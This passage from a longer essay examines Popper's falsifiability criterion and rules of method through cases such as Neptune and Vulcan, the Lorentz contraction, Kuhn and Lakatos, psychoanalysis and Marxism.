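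*The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (Smid, 2022) discusses a simpler case. In August 1951 at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. A defender of the theory that all bread nourishes could make an exception for the bread of that village in that month. The amended theory fits the facts but adds nothing new to test. The defender could instead blame ergot, a poisonous fungus that infects grain. Chemists could then test the flour for ergot, and doctors could check whether bread containing it makes people ill elsewhere.

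Popper's rule favours the ergot explanation, as it should, but his own method of comparing theories by inclusion does not. A successfully rescued system must allow the observation that refuted the original. It therefore cannot rule out everything the original did, and inclusion can never rank it above the original. For example, "All bread nourishes" rules out harmful bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit, while both amended theories allow it.

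The rule works better as a demand for independent tests. The philosopher John Worrall says that in a bad rescue, the amended system accounts for the phenomena that caused the trouble, but scientists can test it only by the phenomena that already tested its predecessor. This captures what Popper wanted without requiring anyone to measure whether the total amount ruled out has gone up or down.

### The Duhem–Quine problem

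The rule also has to cope with Duhem's argument. Suppose that a scientist derives a prediction p from a theory T, together with auxiliary hypotheses A and initial conditions I, and that p turns out to be false. *Modus tollens* then gives:

1. If T, A and I are all true, then p is true.
2. p is false.
3. Therefore T, A and I are not all true.

Suppose a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply a prediction p, and someone reports that p is false. Then at least one of T, A and the report is false. That leaves seven possible combinations of truth and falsity, and T is true in three of them. Logic does not determine which combination is the actual one. In practice, A stands for many assumptions, including some about how the instruments work, and the report is also open to doubt.

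Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment comparing the speed of light in air and in water. Newton's followers thought that light consists of particles, and explained refraction by supposing that water attracts the particles and speeds them up. The wave theory implied that light travels more slowly in water. Foucault found that it does, and many scientists concluded that light is not made of particles. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted a group of assumptions taken together. Light might still consist of particles, he argued, if Newton's followers were wrong about how water affects them.

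In a footnote, Popper says that Duhem rejected crucial experiments because he thought of them as verifications, and replies that crucial *falsifying* experiments are possible. Duhem did deny that eliminating one theory establishes its rival, but he also denied that an experiment can eliminate a single hypothesis in isolation, and Popper's reply overlooks this second point.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis* (Thornton, 2007) quotes his claim that our statements face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Quine thought that we can keep any statement if we are willing to make changes elsewhere. This is a bolder claim than Duhem's that logic does not single out the false assumption, because it requires that a suitable replacement for some other assumption always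 be available.

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics, attacked the bolder claim. He granted that any hypothesis can be saved trivially by adding the conflicting observation itself as an extra assumption. An astronomer could "explain" the path of a planet by assuming that the planet takes that path. But Grünbaum saw no reason to believe that a non-trivial rescue is always possible. *Grünbaum on “The Duhemian Argument”* (1965) defends Duhem by pointing out that he never said it was. Duhem thought that a physicist who tries to save a theory by changing an auxiliary hypothesis may fail, and that the attempt is justified only if the amended theory agrees with experiment.

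Duhem's weaker claim is correct, and Popper had made it himself in 1934. He wrote that often only the investigator's "scientific instinct" suggests where to look for the mistake. He added that the decisive change may be to an assumption everyone had considered harmless, as when Einstein revised the concept of simultaneity.

Popper thought that scientists could narrow down which part of a theoretical system was responsible for a failed prediction. They can rule out any part that the prediction does not depend on. They can also use differences in generality. Suppose that physicists explain a well-tested law about gases by a new, more general hypothesis about molecules. If the new hypothesis leads to a further prediction that fails, while the old law continues to pass its tests, it is reasonable to attribute the failure to the new hypothesis. Thornton reports that Popper later put more emphasis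 on background knowledge, the assumptions that scientists provisionally accept in order to test something else. Scientists can challenge any of these assumptions, but Popper thought that in many cases they can find out which hypothesis is responsible for a refutation.

Thornton considers this reply plausible but inconsistent with the rest of Popper's philosophy. If scientists accept observation reports by a decision that experience does not justify, he argues, Popper has to become a holist like Quine. That goes too far, because Popper accepted that scientists test whole systems and never claimed that a refutation was beyond doubt, but he rejected the further holist claim that there is no rational way to decide which part of a system is at fault. His suggestions for deciding this are rules of thumb, though, and two episodes in the history of astronomy show how much they leave undecided.

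### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the 1840s the planet was clearly departing from its predicted path. The prediction rested on Newton's laws, the masses and positions of the known planets, and the assumption that no other body was disturbing Uranus. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law held exactly so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, kept the law and dropped the assumption. He calculated where an unknown planet must be to pull Uranus off course, and in September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune within one degree of that place. Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, recall the discovery's reputation as the zenith of Newtonian mechanics.

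In Popper's terms, Le Verrier had added an auxiliary hypothesis, and it was a good one because anyone with a telescope and a star chart could test it. At the time, the only evidence for the new planet was the motion of Uranus, which the planet was meant to explain. Smid sees no sign that scientists objected to the hypothesis for this reason. Popper's rule also permits it, because the rule requires only that independent evidence be obtainable.

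Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. Astronomers measure this movement in arcseconds, each 1/3,600 of a degree. According to ThatsMaths' *Mercury’s Mercurial Orbit* (2022), nineteenth-century astronomers expected an advance of 527 arcseconds per century and observed about 565, which left 38 unexplained. Koberlein's *Small Changes* gives modern figures of 531.65 for the Newtonian prediction and 574.10 for the observed advance, a gap of 42.45. At that rate the discrepancy takes more than 4,000 years to reach half a degree, the apparent width of the full Moon.

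In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that a planet inside Mercury's orbit was causing the anomaly in Mercury's motion. In his report, quoted in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, he also allowed for a group of smaller bodies. He became so confident of the planet that he named it Vulcan (Chapman 2001, *Le Verrier*). Several observers thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. Le Verrier died in 1877, still convinced that he had discovered another planet (MacTutor).

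Others tried changing the law of gravitation instead. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance, and in 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of about 2.00000016 in place of 2 would account for Mercury's motion. This proposal was also testable because it implied an extra advance in the Moon's orbit, and more accurate work on the Moon's motion counted against it. Einstein solved the problem in 1915. His general theory of relativity implies an additional advance of 42.98 arcseconds per century for Mercury, which agrees with Koberlein's figure of 42.45 within the observational uncertainty of about 0.65.

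Le Verrier argued for Neptune and Vulcan in the same way. In each case he kept Newton's laws, gave up the assumption that there were no undiscovered bodies, and said roughly where to look. Both hypotheses satisfy Popper's rule, which identifies rescues worth trying but was never meant to predict which ones will work.

The two cases also help to show the limits of what scientists can decide. Le Verrier was free to decide which assumption to give up, since logic did not determine the choice, but he had no control over what astronomers then found in the sky.

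The aftermath of the failed search for Vulcan is more awkward for Popper. The advance of Mercury's perihelion was a reproducible effect that contradicted the combination of Newton's theory and everything astronomers believed about the solar system. Yet they kept using the theory for more than half a century, despite the known discrepancy, until Einstein offered a better one.

### The contraction hypothesis

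As his example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis, Popper chose one from the physics of light. In the late nineteenth century physicists thought that light travels at a fixed speed c through a medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along arms at right angles to each other, and brought them back together with mirrors. If the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v in the direction of one arm, and both arms have length L, the times for the round trips should be:

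- (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along the arm that points in the direction of motion
- (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) along the other arm

The light on the arm that points in the direction of motion should therefore arrive slightly late, and turning the apparatus should visibly shift the pattern the two beams form when they meet. Michelson and Morley found no shift of the expected size. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that a body moving through the ether shrinks in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, the contraction is about five parts in a billion, which makes the two travel times exactly equal.

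In 1934 Popper wrote that the Lorentz contraction hypothesis "had no falsifiable consequences" and merely restored agreement between theory and experiment. But Einstein's theory of relativity predicted new effects. Grünbaum showed in 1959 that Popper was wrong about the contraction, using an experiment that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had published in 1932. *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction* (Giovanelli, 2017) traces Grünbaum's argument back to earlier work by Reichenbach.

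Kennedy and Thorndike used an interferometer with arms of unequal length. If bodies contract as Lorentz supposed, light takes (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) to go along an arm of length L and back, whichever way the arm points, where v is the Earth's speed through the ether. The times for arms of lengths L₁ and L₂ differ by (2(L₁ − L₂)/c) / √(1 − v²/c²), which depends on v unless the arms are equal. Since v should vary as the Earth rotates and goes round the Sun, the interference pattern should shift over a day and over a year. Kennedy and Thorndike found no such shift. Contraction alone therefore gives a false prediction, and a defender of the ether has to repair it by adding that moving clocks run slow.

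A hypothesis that makes a false prediction is testable. Popper conceded the point in a later footnote, where he called his original statement "a mistake". He added that the contraction hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's theory and so might illustrate *degrees* of adhocness. ("Ad hoc" is the usual term for a hypothesis that someone has made up just to deal with a particular difficulty.)

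*Independent Testability*, a later article on the two experiments, disputes whether they differ enough for Kennedy and Thorndike's to count as an independent test. Smid argues instead that "ad hoc" cannot simply mean "untestable", because physicists regarded the contraction hypothesis as ad hoc even though it had testable consequences. He proposes that a solution is ad hoc when it fails to explain how the problem arose, or how the solution removes it, and we can reasonably ask for an explanation. This definition fits the exemption for the bread of Pont-Saint-Esprit well, but it fits the contraction hypothesis less well because Lorentz did offer an explanation. He supposed that electromagnetic forces hold bodies together and that motion through the ether affects these forces.

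Smid is probably right about how scientists use the term. But Popper could give up the word and keep the rule, since his aim was to say which hypotheses scientists should accept, not which ones they call ad hoc. More importantly, his mistake shows that the verdict that a hypothesis is a mere stratagem is itself a conjecture. One testable consequence is enough to show that a hypothesis is testable, but to show that it is untestable, someone has to consider everything that might follow from it in combination with other assumptions, including experiments that nobody has thought of. In this case the relevant experiment was already two years old when Popper's book appeared. Scientists who act on such a verdict too quickly may throw away a hypothesis they could have tested.

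### Kuhn and Lakatos

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, argued that Popper had misdescribed what most scientists do. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) includes a paper that Kuhn read at a London symposium in 1965, with Popper in the chair. Kuhn distinguished "normal science", which makes up the overwhelming majority of basic research, from the rare episodes in which scientists replace a fundamental theory. In normal science they take the current theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. A chemist may guess that an unknown substance contains the salt of a rare earth, and then test the guess. If the test fails, colleagues blame the chemist's guess rather than chemistry. In Kuhn's words, "it is the individual scientist rather than current theory which is tested".

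Kuhn agreed with Popper that science does not grow merely by piling up results, and that scientists sometimes overthrow an accepted theory. But he thought Popper's favourite examples, such as the eclipse observations of 1919, came from those exceptional episodes, which happen when a field is in crisis after repeated failures by its best practitioners, or when a rival theory is available. Kuhn also reversed Popper's criterion. He said that philosophers have always debated fundamentals, and that a field becomes a science when its members stop doing so and start solving puzzles.

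The history of Mercury supports Kuhn's description. For decades astronomers treated the discrepancy as a puzzle to solve within Newton's theory, and it counted heavily against the theory only once Einstein's could replace it. Popper, in his reply, accepted that normal science exists but regarded it as a danger, because it trains people to apply a ruling theory without questioning it. He also admitted that some dogmatism is useful, because scientists who give up a theory at the first difficulty will never find out how much it can do.

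That admission answers part of Kuhn's objection. It leaves Popper's rules as standards for judging how a theory is defended, and these can apply even if nobody attacks the theory for long periods. Kuhn's evidence about what scientists usually do cannot prove these standards wrong, but it does show that science can progress while most scientists ignore them most of the time. Popper never adequately explained why it can.

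Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher and Popper's colleague in London, accepted much of Kuhn's history of science but wanted to keep a rational standard for changing theories. He argued that some of the most admired theories do not by themselves forbid anything observable. Newton's laws forbid a planet to take a certain path only if we assume that nothing else is influencing it, and a scientist can always drop that assumption.

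Imre Lakatos illustrated how a theory can be shielded with the story of an imaginary planet that strays from the path predicted by Newton's theory. An astronomer proposes that an unseen planet, too small for existing telescopes, is disturbing it. A larger telescope reveals nothing, so the astronomer proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the unseen planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so the astronomer suggests that a magnetic field has upset the satellite's instruments. He could keep adding hypotheses for as long as he could think of new ones. Each is independently testable, as Popper's rule requires, yet Newton's theory comes no closer to refutation.

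Lakatos concluded that we should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a "hard core", such as Newton's laws, which scientists agree to protect by revising the auxiliary hypotheses around it. A programme is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the revisions only explain facts that others have already discovered. On this account the prediction of Neptune was a success for the Newtonian programme, and the failure to find Vulcan did not refute it. Lakatos thought scientists should replace a programme when a rival explains its successes and predicts more.

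Lakatos departs from Popper less than he appears to. The hard core is a convention, and Popper's rules seem to forbid protecting it. But Popper too had come to require, in *Conjectures and Refutations*, that a new theory pass some of its new tests as well as being open to them. By that standard the astronomer in Lakatos's story is doing badly, because all the hypotheses have failed. Lakatos adds the idea of tracking successes and failures over time, and the case of Mercury suggests that he was right to add it. No single observation between 1859 and 1915 made it unreasonable to keep working with Newton's theory, but a growing list of failed repairs made it more reasonable to look for another.

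Neither Popper nor Lakatos can say when scientists should stop defending a theory. Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme may recover, so someone who sticks with it is not necessarily irrational. Popper's rules forbid certain defences but do not limit how many permissible ones scientists can use. If there is no such limit, deciding that a theory has failed is partly a judgment about where effort is best spent. Competent scientists may reasonably disagree about that for years, though they can agree much sooner that a particular repair has failed.

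## The criterion and the rules of method as conventions

Two groups of physicists may accept the same equations of Newtonian mechanics, although one treats the theory as beyond question and the other keeps testing it. The theory has the same potential falsifiers for both groups, so a purely logical definition of science cannot separate them. Popper wanted to separate them because he thought that turning an obsolete theory into an unquestionable truth was a common form of metaphysics, so he proposed to characterise science partly by what scientists do with their theories. This requires rules of method, because whether scientists should look for reports that would contradict a theory cannot be decided by logic alone, even though whether a given report would contradict it can.

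Popper regarded both his criterion of demarcation and the rules of method as conventions. He called the criterion a proposal, meaning that he was recommending a way to use the words "empirical science". As the philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla explains in Mapping Ignorance's *Karl Popper’s ‘constitution of science’ (1)*, the choice of rules is conventional, but the truth of the theories that scientists reach by following them is not.

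### The rules of the game

Popper compared the rules of method with those of chess. Someone could write a book about the rules of chess and call it "The Logic of Chess", but few people would think that those rules belong to logic. He meant the title of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in the same way. One can define chess by stating its rules, and he thought one could define empirical science by stating its rules too. He gave two simple examples:

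- The game of science has no end. Anyone who decides that scientific statements need no more tests, and counts them as finally verified, has retired from the game.
- Once a hypothesis has stood up to tests, scientists may not drop it without a good reason, such as the falsification of one of its consequences or the arrival of a more testable replacement.

Popper's first rule requires every statement to remain open to testing, but scientists need not keep testing the same one forever. The second rule prevents them from abandoning a successful theory out of boredom.

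Popper's supreme rule forbids any other rule that protects a statement from falsification. It excludes a rule such as "Never question Newton", but it does not imply his second example, because a community that dropped hypotheses on a whim would not be protecting them from falsification. Popper acknowledged that the link between the rules and his criterion was not strictly deductive. He designed the rules so that scientists could apply the criterion. He wrote that if scientists decide never to test a theory again, it is no longer falsifiable. By his own logical definition, however, the theory remains falsifiable even when nobody is trying to refute it.

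The comparison with chess fits less well when someone breaks a rule. A player who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, but a chemist who ignores a failed test still seems to be a scientist, though a bad one. In Mapping Ignorance's *Karl Popper’s ‘constitution of science’ (2)*, Zamora Bonilla suggests reading the rules as an ideal that research approaches more or less closely. This suits Popper's purposes better than a strict definition, under which a single lapse would put a chemist outside science.

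The philosopher of science Howard Sankey points out that people practised science before Popper proposed rules for it. Popper could answer that they followed the rules without writing them down, as people speak grammatically before anyone has written a grammar. But that would be a factual claim about how scientists behave, and he did not want his theory of method to rest on such claims.

### The case against naturalism

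Popper used "naturalistic" for the view that method is a subject for empirical science, and that we discover it by studying what scientists do. He granted that such studies have some value, but his main objection was that they presuppose a decision about whom to study. For example, a survey that included astrologers would find different methods from one that left them out, and observing either group can't settle who ought to be in the sample. Popper concluded that what we call a science, and whom we call a scientist, "must always remain a matter of convention or decision". He argued that naturalists who think they have discovered a fact about method have only proposed a convention, and that a convention mistaken for a fact is liable to become a dogma.

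Popper also doubted that observation could settle the disputes that interested him, such as whether science uses a principle of induction. He suggested comparing two systems of rules, one with the principle and one without, to see whether the principle leads to inconsistencies and whether we need it. He thought it failed both tests, so he could reject it without showing that no scientist had ever used it.

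This is a good argument against anyone who hopes to derive the whole of scientific method from how scientists behave. It is less effective against a more modest naturalism. Medical researchers prefer trials in which neither the patients nor the doctors know who is receiving the drug, because they have found that people's expectations affect the results. They could not have worked out that rule from a definition of science.

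Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, treated rules of method in general as conditional advice of this kind: to achieve aim A, follow method B. Historians can then investigate whether people who followed the method achieved the aim. Popper came close to this view in a later footnote, where he said that a problem of method is always a problem of the fitness of means to ends. Gerald Doppelt objects that Laudan's account poorly explains scientists' debates about rival rules, and proposes that at least some rules are foundational standards. Popper would have been more troubled by another difficulty, which is that a record of past successes supports a rule for future use only on the inductive assumption that what has worked before will go on working.

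### How to argue for a convention

Popper thought the only rational way to argue for his proposals was to work out their consequences and show that they helped to solve problems in the theory of knowledge. He quoted the mathematician Karl Menger, who said that definitions are dogmas and that only the conclusions drawn from them can give new insight. Popper held that philosophers should accept his definition of science only if it exposes inconsistencies in older theories and avoids the same difficulties.

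Popper's treatment of causality is an example. The principle that every event has a causal explanation has no potential falsifiers, since failing to find an explanation never proves that there is none. Popper neither accepted nor rejected the principle, but replaced it with the rule that scientists should never give up looking for universal laws or trying to explain the events they can describe. A rule doesn't have to be proved true, so the old dispute about how to prove the principle no longer stands in the way of research. This resembles Schlick's treatment of natural laws as prescriptions, which Popper had rejected, but laws would lose their potential falsifiers if treated this way, while the principle of causality has none to lose.

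Critics often object that the criterion of falsifiability is not itself falsifiable. This is true, but it would damage Popper's position only if he had claimed that the criterion belonged to empirical science or that unfalsifiable statements were meaningless. Members of the Vienna Circle had made a stronger objection, that a theory of method that was neither logic nor empirical science could only be nonsense. That objection depends on the view of meaning that Popper rejected.

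Popper still needed to explain how anyone could criticise the criterion, because a proposal that nothing could count against would be a dogma too. In a later note he described testing as an important part of critical discussion, a more general practice that can include philosophical proposals. For example, probability statements cause a problem for his definition. The problem doesn't falsify the criterion, but Popper recognised that it would be a reason to give the criterion up if he could not solve it.

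It is harder to say whether the criterion is arbitrary. Popper admitted that "value judgments and predilections" had guided him. He hoped his proposal would appeal to people who value logical rigour and freedom from dogmatism, and who enjoy discoveries that raise unexpected questions. Dingler, who wanted science to consist of absolutely certain truths, would reject it, and Popper did not try to prove that Dingler had the wrong aim. In 1934 he wrote that people can reasonably discuss such a convention only if they share some purpose, and that the choice of purpose is a decision "going beyond rational argument".

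He softened this in a footnote to the English edition, where he wrote that reasonable discussion is always possible between people who are interested in truth and ready to pay attention to each other. This allows more people to argue usefully, but they must still share an aim, since an interest in truth is itself an aim. He also kept the original sentence about the choice of purpose.

Argument can play a larger part than Popper's phrase suggests. He could tell Dingler what he would lose by insisting on certainty, and he did so in general terms when he wrote that people who insist on strict proof or disproof will never learn from experience how wrong they are. Dingler may accept that loss. If so, the two disagree about which aims are worth having, and if that made Popper's choice arbitrary, every choice of a basic aim would be arbitrary.

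Popper also said, in some tension with his rejection of naturalism, that scientists would judge his definition by how far it conformed to their "intuitive idea" of what they were trying to achieve. In 1974 he went further, saying that he had first described "great or heroic" science, such as the work of Kepler, Newton and Einstein, and had then looked for a criterion that roughly picked it out. Although neither appeal amounts to a survey of scientists' behaviour, both make the criterion answerable to judgments about existing science, so it is not simply the free stipulation that the comparison with chess suggests.

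### Do the rules serve the aims of science?

Even if readers accept Popper's aim, he still has to show that his rules are a good way of achieving it. Maxwell (1972) argues in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* that Popper never does. Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher at University College London, was sympathetic to Popper and thought that several familiar criticisms did little harm. In his view, if scientists often break the rules, they may simply be using poor methods. If it sometimes helps to treat a new theory leniently until its supporters have developed it, that shows only that good long-term rules have short-term exceptions.

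Maxwell considers four aims that Popper might give to science:

1. To accept and reject theories as Popper's rules direct.
2. To propose, and then falsify, theories of increasing content that also explain the successes of their predecessors.
3. To propose theories that, in addition, make successful new predictions before scientists refute them.
4. To propose theories that come closer and closer to the truth.

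The rules serve the first aim by definition, but then satisfying them is no reason to value a theory. For the second aim, Maxwell imagines two conflicting theories. Supporters of the first have made no new predictions for years and keep having to patch it, while supporters of the second predict one new effect after another. Popper's rules favour the second theory. Yet the first may be true, and then scientists who follow the rules will reject the truth and hide the errors in its rival. Nature might even be such that flourishing lines of research lead deeper into error. Popper cannot reply that success makes a theory more likely to be true, because he rejects inductive arguments.

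The third aim depends on what "refute" means. If it means only that the rules require scientists to reject the theory, the aim is no better than the first. If it means that scientists have good grounds for thinking the theory false, Popper again has to show that his rules provide such grounds. The fourth aim is even more ambitious, so the same difficulty applies.

Maxwell anticipates the reply that the choice of rules is also a conjecture, open to criticism though not to proof. He answers that, on Popper's principles, all conjectures about which rules to adopt are equally immune to criticism.

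This last claim goes too far. If an established theory is false, scientists who follow a rule to keep it whatever happens will never drop it because of an observation, whereas scientists who follow Popper's rules might. This criticism of the rival rule involves no induction. But it does not show that Popper's rules are the best available, because scientists who follow them will sometimes accept a mistaken report and reject a true theory. To show that they detect real errors more often than they make this mistake, Popper would need some reason to think that most of the reports scientists accept are true, and he denied that experience could justify any of them. So Maxwell is right that Popper has not shown that his rules offer the best hope of finding errors.

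Maxwell's own remedy is to make explanation a basic aim of science, alongside truth. Scientists can achieve this aim only if the world has a fairly simple underlying structure. They have no reason to believe that it does, but they lose nothing by assuming it, because they will fail anyway if the assumption is false. Given the assumption, it makes sense to prefer theories that explain many observed regularities with few independent principles.

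But a similar argument would justify other enterprises too. Maxwell considers scientology, whose therapists could also say that they lose nothing by assuming whatever their success requires. He replies that physics has had enormous apparent success and scientology has not. This reply is sensible, but it treats past success as a reason for continuing, a kind of argument he had said Popper could not use.

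### A constitution for the scientific community

Popper says little in 1934 about who agrees to the rules of method. Ian Jarvie, a Canadian philosopher, interprets them as an agreement among scientists as a community. According to Club Troppo's *Ian Jarvie on Popper's "social turn"* (2006), Jarvie gathers the supreme rule and fourteen others from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in his book *The Republic of Science* (2001) and calls them a "proto-constitution". One rule is that scientists who have criticised a rival theory should try the same criticism on their own theory.

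In *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, Jarvie (2023) recalls that he first took Popper's "conventions" and "decisions" to be choices that each scientist makes alone. He now thinks that "social institutions" would be a better term, and that the rules operate through laboratories, journals, learned societies and congresses, though he is not sure that Popper saw this clearly. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) supports this reading, since Popper argues there that a scientifically trained Robinson Crusoe could not do science for long without other people to criticise his results. In 1959 Popper added that few of us try hard to overthrow our own solutions, but "other people, fortunately, will supply the criticism for us".

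Popper's rules are more realistic if they apply to the scientific community rather than to each scientist separately. Kuhn had found that most scientists take the ruling theory for granted, which seems to break the rules if each scientist must follow them. If the rules apply to the community, some scientists can defend a theory stubbornly as long as others are free to attack it. Zamora Bonilla makes the related point that testing one theory severely may require scientists to hold others fixed, such as assumptions about their instruments. Science as a whole may therefore not become more testable when everyone exposes their own work to as many tests as possible.

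But a constitution also has to settle who decides when members disagree, and Popper's rules do not. Jarvie complains that Popper modelled science on a Socratic seminar, where anyone can take part as an equal and only argument counts. Actual science has rival parties, senior figures and expensive equipment, and these affect which papers journals accept and what students learn. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that science had to be hierarchical, because only experts are competent to judge it. Jarvie thinks that politics cannot be removed from science and that a theory of method should deal with it. A field could adopt all of Popper's rules and still ignore its critics if the same few people ran its journals and decided which objections deserved a reply.

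## Disputed cases: psychoanalysis, Marxism, evolution and string theory

Popper called some theories unscientific because no possible observation would contradict them, and others because their supporters would not accept a refutation. The first complaint is about a theory's logic and the second is about people's conduct. The second can apply without the first, since a dogmatic person may defend a highly testable theory.

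Critics noticed the ambiguity by the late 1950s. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, reports that the philosopher Michael Martin split the question of whether a theory is refutable into four. Two are whether its supporters will specify what would count against it, and whether they will accept any unfavourable evidence instead of explaining it all away. The other two are whether the links between the theory's terms and observations are clear and, if not, whether someone could make them clear. Martin set the last question aside because the answer is always yes, even for the claim that the Absolute is perfect and developing in history.

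### Psychoanalysis

Sigmund Freud held that unconscious wishes drive much of human behaviour, and that people repress the unacceptable ones, keeping them out of consciousness. Popper's main example, in *Science*, the published text of his 1953 lecture, compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who sacrifices his life trying to save the child. Popper argued that a Freudian can explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse into something acceptable. A follower of Adler can explain both by feelings of inferiority, because one man needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the other that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that would count against either theory.

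Popper did not think the theories of Freud and Adler worthless, and he expected that much of what they had noticed would one day find a place in a testable psychology. But in 1974 he still held that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers", a remark Grünbaum quotes in *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation*. This is a claim about logic, so a single potential falsifier would refute it.

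Adolf Grünbaum, who had already corrected Popper about the contraction hypothesis, thought that Freud's writings contained several falsifiable claims. He also objected to the drowning example, as Von Eckardt explains, on the grounds that one example cannot establish a claim about everything that follows from a theory. Some men do drown children and others die saving them, so a good psychological theory should be able to explain both. A Freudian can explain whatever a man does only by assuming, without independent evidence, whatever is convenient about his childhood. Physicists who assumed unseen masses just as freely could explain any planetary orbit.

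Popper's point was partly that Freud could not have predicted what either man would do. But a theory that predicts no single act may still rule out a pattern of acts. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon gave the example of a patient whose analyst says he is unconsciously hostile to his father. Hostility can show itself in many ways, so any one thing the patient does may be consistent with this, but his behaviour over several years could still be inconsistent with it.

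Grünbaum's best-known counterexample is Freud's claim that repressed homosexuality is a necessary cause of paranoia. If the taboo on homosexuality weakens, fewer men should repress such feelings, so paranoia among men should become rarer. Like predictions in astronomy, this one requires further assumptions, for instance that the taboo is a main cause of the repression and that psychiatrists keep diagnosing paranoia the same way.

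Psychologists have also used individual patients to test Freud's hypothesis that repressed homosexual desire causes paranoia. In 1958 Harold Zamansky showed hospital patients pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and measured how long they looked at each. Men with paranoid delusions looked longer at the pictures of men than other schizophrenic patients did. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that repression causes paranoia, and it could easily have been the opposite.

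In 1915 Freud described a case that seemed to contradict his theory of paranoia. A lawyer had sent him a young woman who believed that her lover had arranged for someone to photograph them together, and Freud could find no sign of the attachment to another woman that the theory required. He wrote that he must either give up the theory or accept that she was not paranoid and that the event had really happened. At a second interview she mentioned an elderly woman who was her superior at work. Freud decided that the delusion had originally been about this woman, and kept the theory. Grünbaum cites the case because Freud said what would refute him, though a critic could cite it to show how readily Freud found the evidence he needed.

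Sass (1998) accepts that the claim about paranoia may yield refutable predictions but objects that many of Freud's other claims clearly do not. This objection does not save Popper's charge, because by his definition one falsifiable part makes a whole system falsifiable, but it does limit what Grünbaum's example can show. If a psychologist can derive the prediction about paranoia without mentioning the id, the ego and the super-ego, testing it does not test Freud's account of those three parts of the mind. Popper thought that account had no better claim to be science than Homer's stories about Olympus. The philosopher Ernest Nagel made a related complaint that Freud expressed himself too loosely for anyone to tell whether a supposed consequence followed from the theory.

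The other charge is about how analysts behave. Popper asked in a footnote whether they had ever agreed on a clinical observation that would refute psychoanalysis itself, as opposed to a particular diagnosis. The philosopher Frank Cioffi went further and argued that Freud's procedures served to prevent refutation. According to Cioffi, Freud cited the observed behaviour of children as evidence, but when such observations went against him, he replied that only material from analytic sessions was reliable.

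Grünbaum agreed that most of Freud's defenders, and sometimes Freud, were unwilling to accept adverse evidence, but he thought Cioffi's general verdict unfair. In 1897 Freud gave up his hypothesis that adult hysteria results from sexual abuse in childhood, partly because it implied that abuse was far more common than he could believe. He later accepted that the recurring nightmares of soldiers traumatised by war contradicted his theory of dreams. Popper could reply that Freud gave up only particular hypotheses and never psychoanalysis itself, but Popper did not call astronomy a pseudoscience because astronomers gave up the hypothetical planet Vulcan and kept Newton's theory.

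Grünbaum was still critical of Freud. He told Simply Charly's *Testing Freud* (2010) that the evidence from patients in treatment gave Freud's main hypotheses remarkably weak support. Analysts may suggest to patients the memories and interpretations that they then count as confirmation, and they also lack controls. Grünbaum imagined someone who claims that drinking coffee every day for two weeks cures a cold. However many coffee drinkers recover in that time, their recovery is evidence for the claim only if people who drink no coffee do worse. Popper had assumed that anyone who believed in inductive support would have to be impressed by the analysts' thousands of confirming cases. Grünbaum's example shows why they need not be, and his objection to psychoanalysis is strong even though the theory is falsifiable.

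### Marxism

Popper's case against Marxism was different because he thought Marx's theory had once been testable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind its predictions that capitalism would destroy itself and be replaced by common ownership of the means of production, and that this would happen first in the most highly developed economies. But by the mid-twentieth century capitalism had survived, and communists had taken power in relatively undeveloped countries, beginning with Russia. Popper said that Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. For example, they might blame counter-revolutionaries for capitalism's survival without specifying what these people had done or what to expect next.

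Marx's predictions differ in how testable they are. He set no date for the end of capitalism, so no observation can refute that prediction, and a Marxist can always say that the end has yet to come. His prediction about which economies would abandon capitalism first is much riskier, and the 1917 revolution in Russia contradicts it. Popper was therefore right that Marxism had potential falsifiers, but its most famous prediction, the end of capitalism, was not testable.

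In 1974 Popper wrote that Marxism "broke the methodological rule that we must accept falsification", and that it had been a non-science ever since. Only people can break a rule, so the fault he describes lies with Marxists, and their conduct could not remove the potential falsifiers of what Marx had written. Popper's verdict makes better sense if "Marxism" names two theories, the one Marx stated and a vaguer one that some of his followers later defended. Popper's own rule about changed definitions requires treating these as separate systems. On this reading, Marx's theory is scientific but refuted, and only the later theory might be unfalsifiable.

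At least one repair to Marxism was testable. Lenin argued during the First World War that capitalists in the rich countries were using colonial profits to buy off part of their own working class, which would explain why revolution had not broken out there. If so, workers should have done worse in rich countries without colonies. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* Popper replied that workers in Scandinavia and Czechoslovakia had done well without them. Since he treated this as evidence against Lenin's proposal, the proposal was, by his own standards, a legitimate auxiliary hypothesis, though one the evidence counted against.

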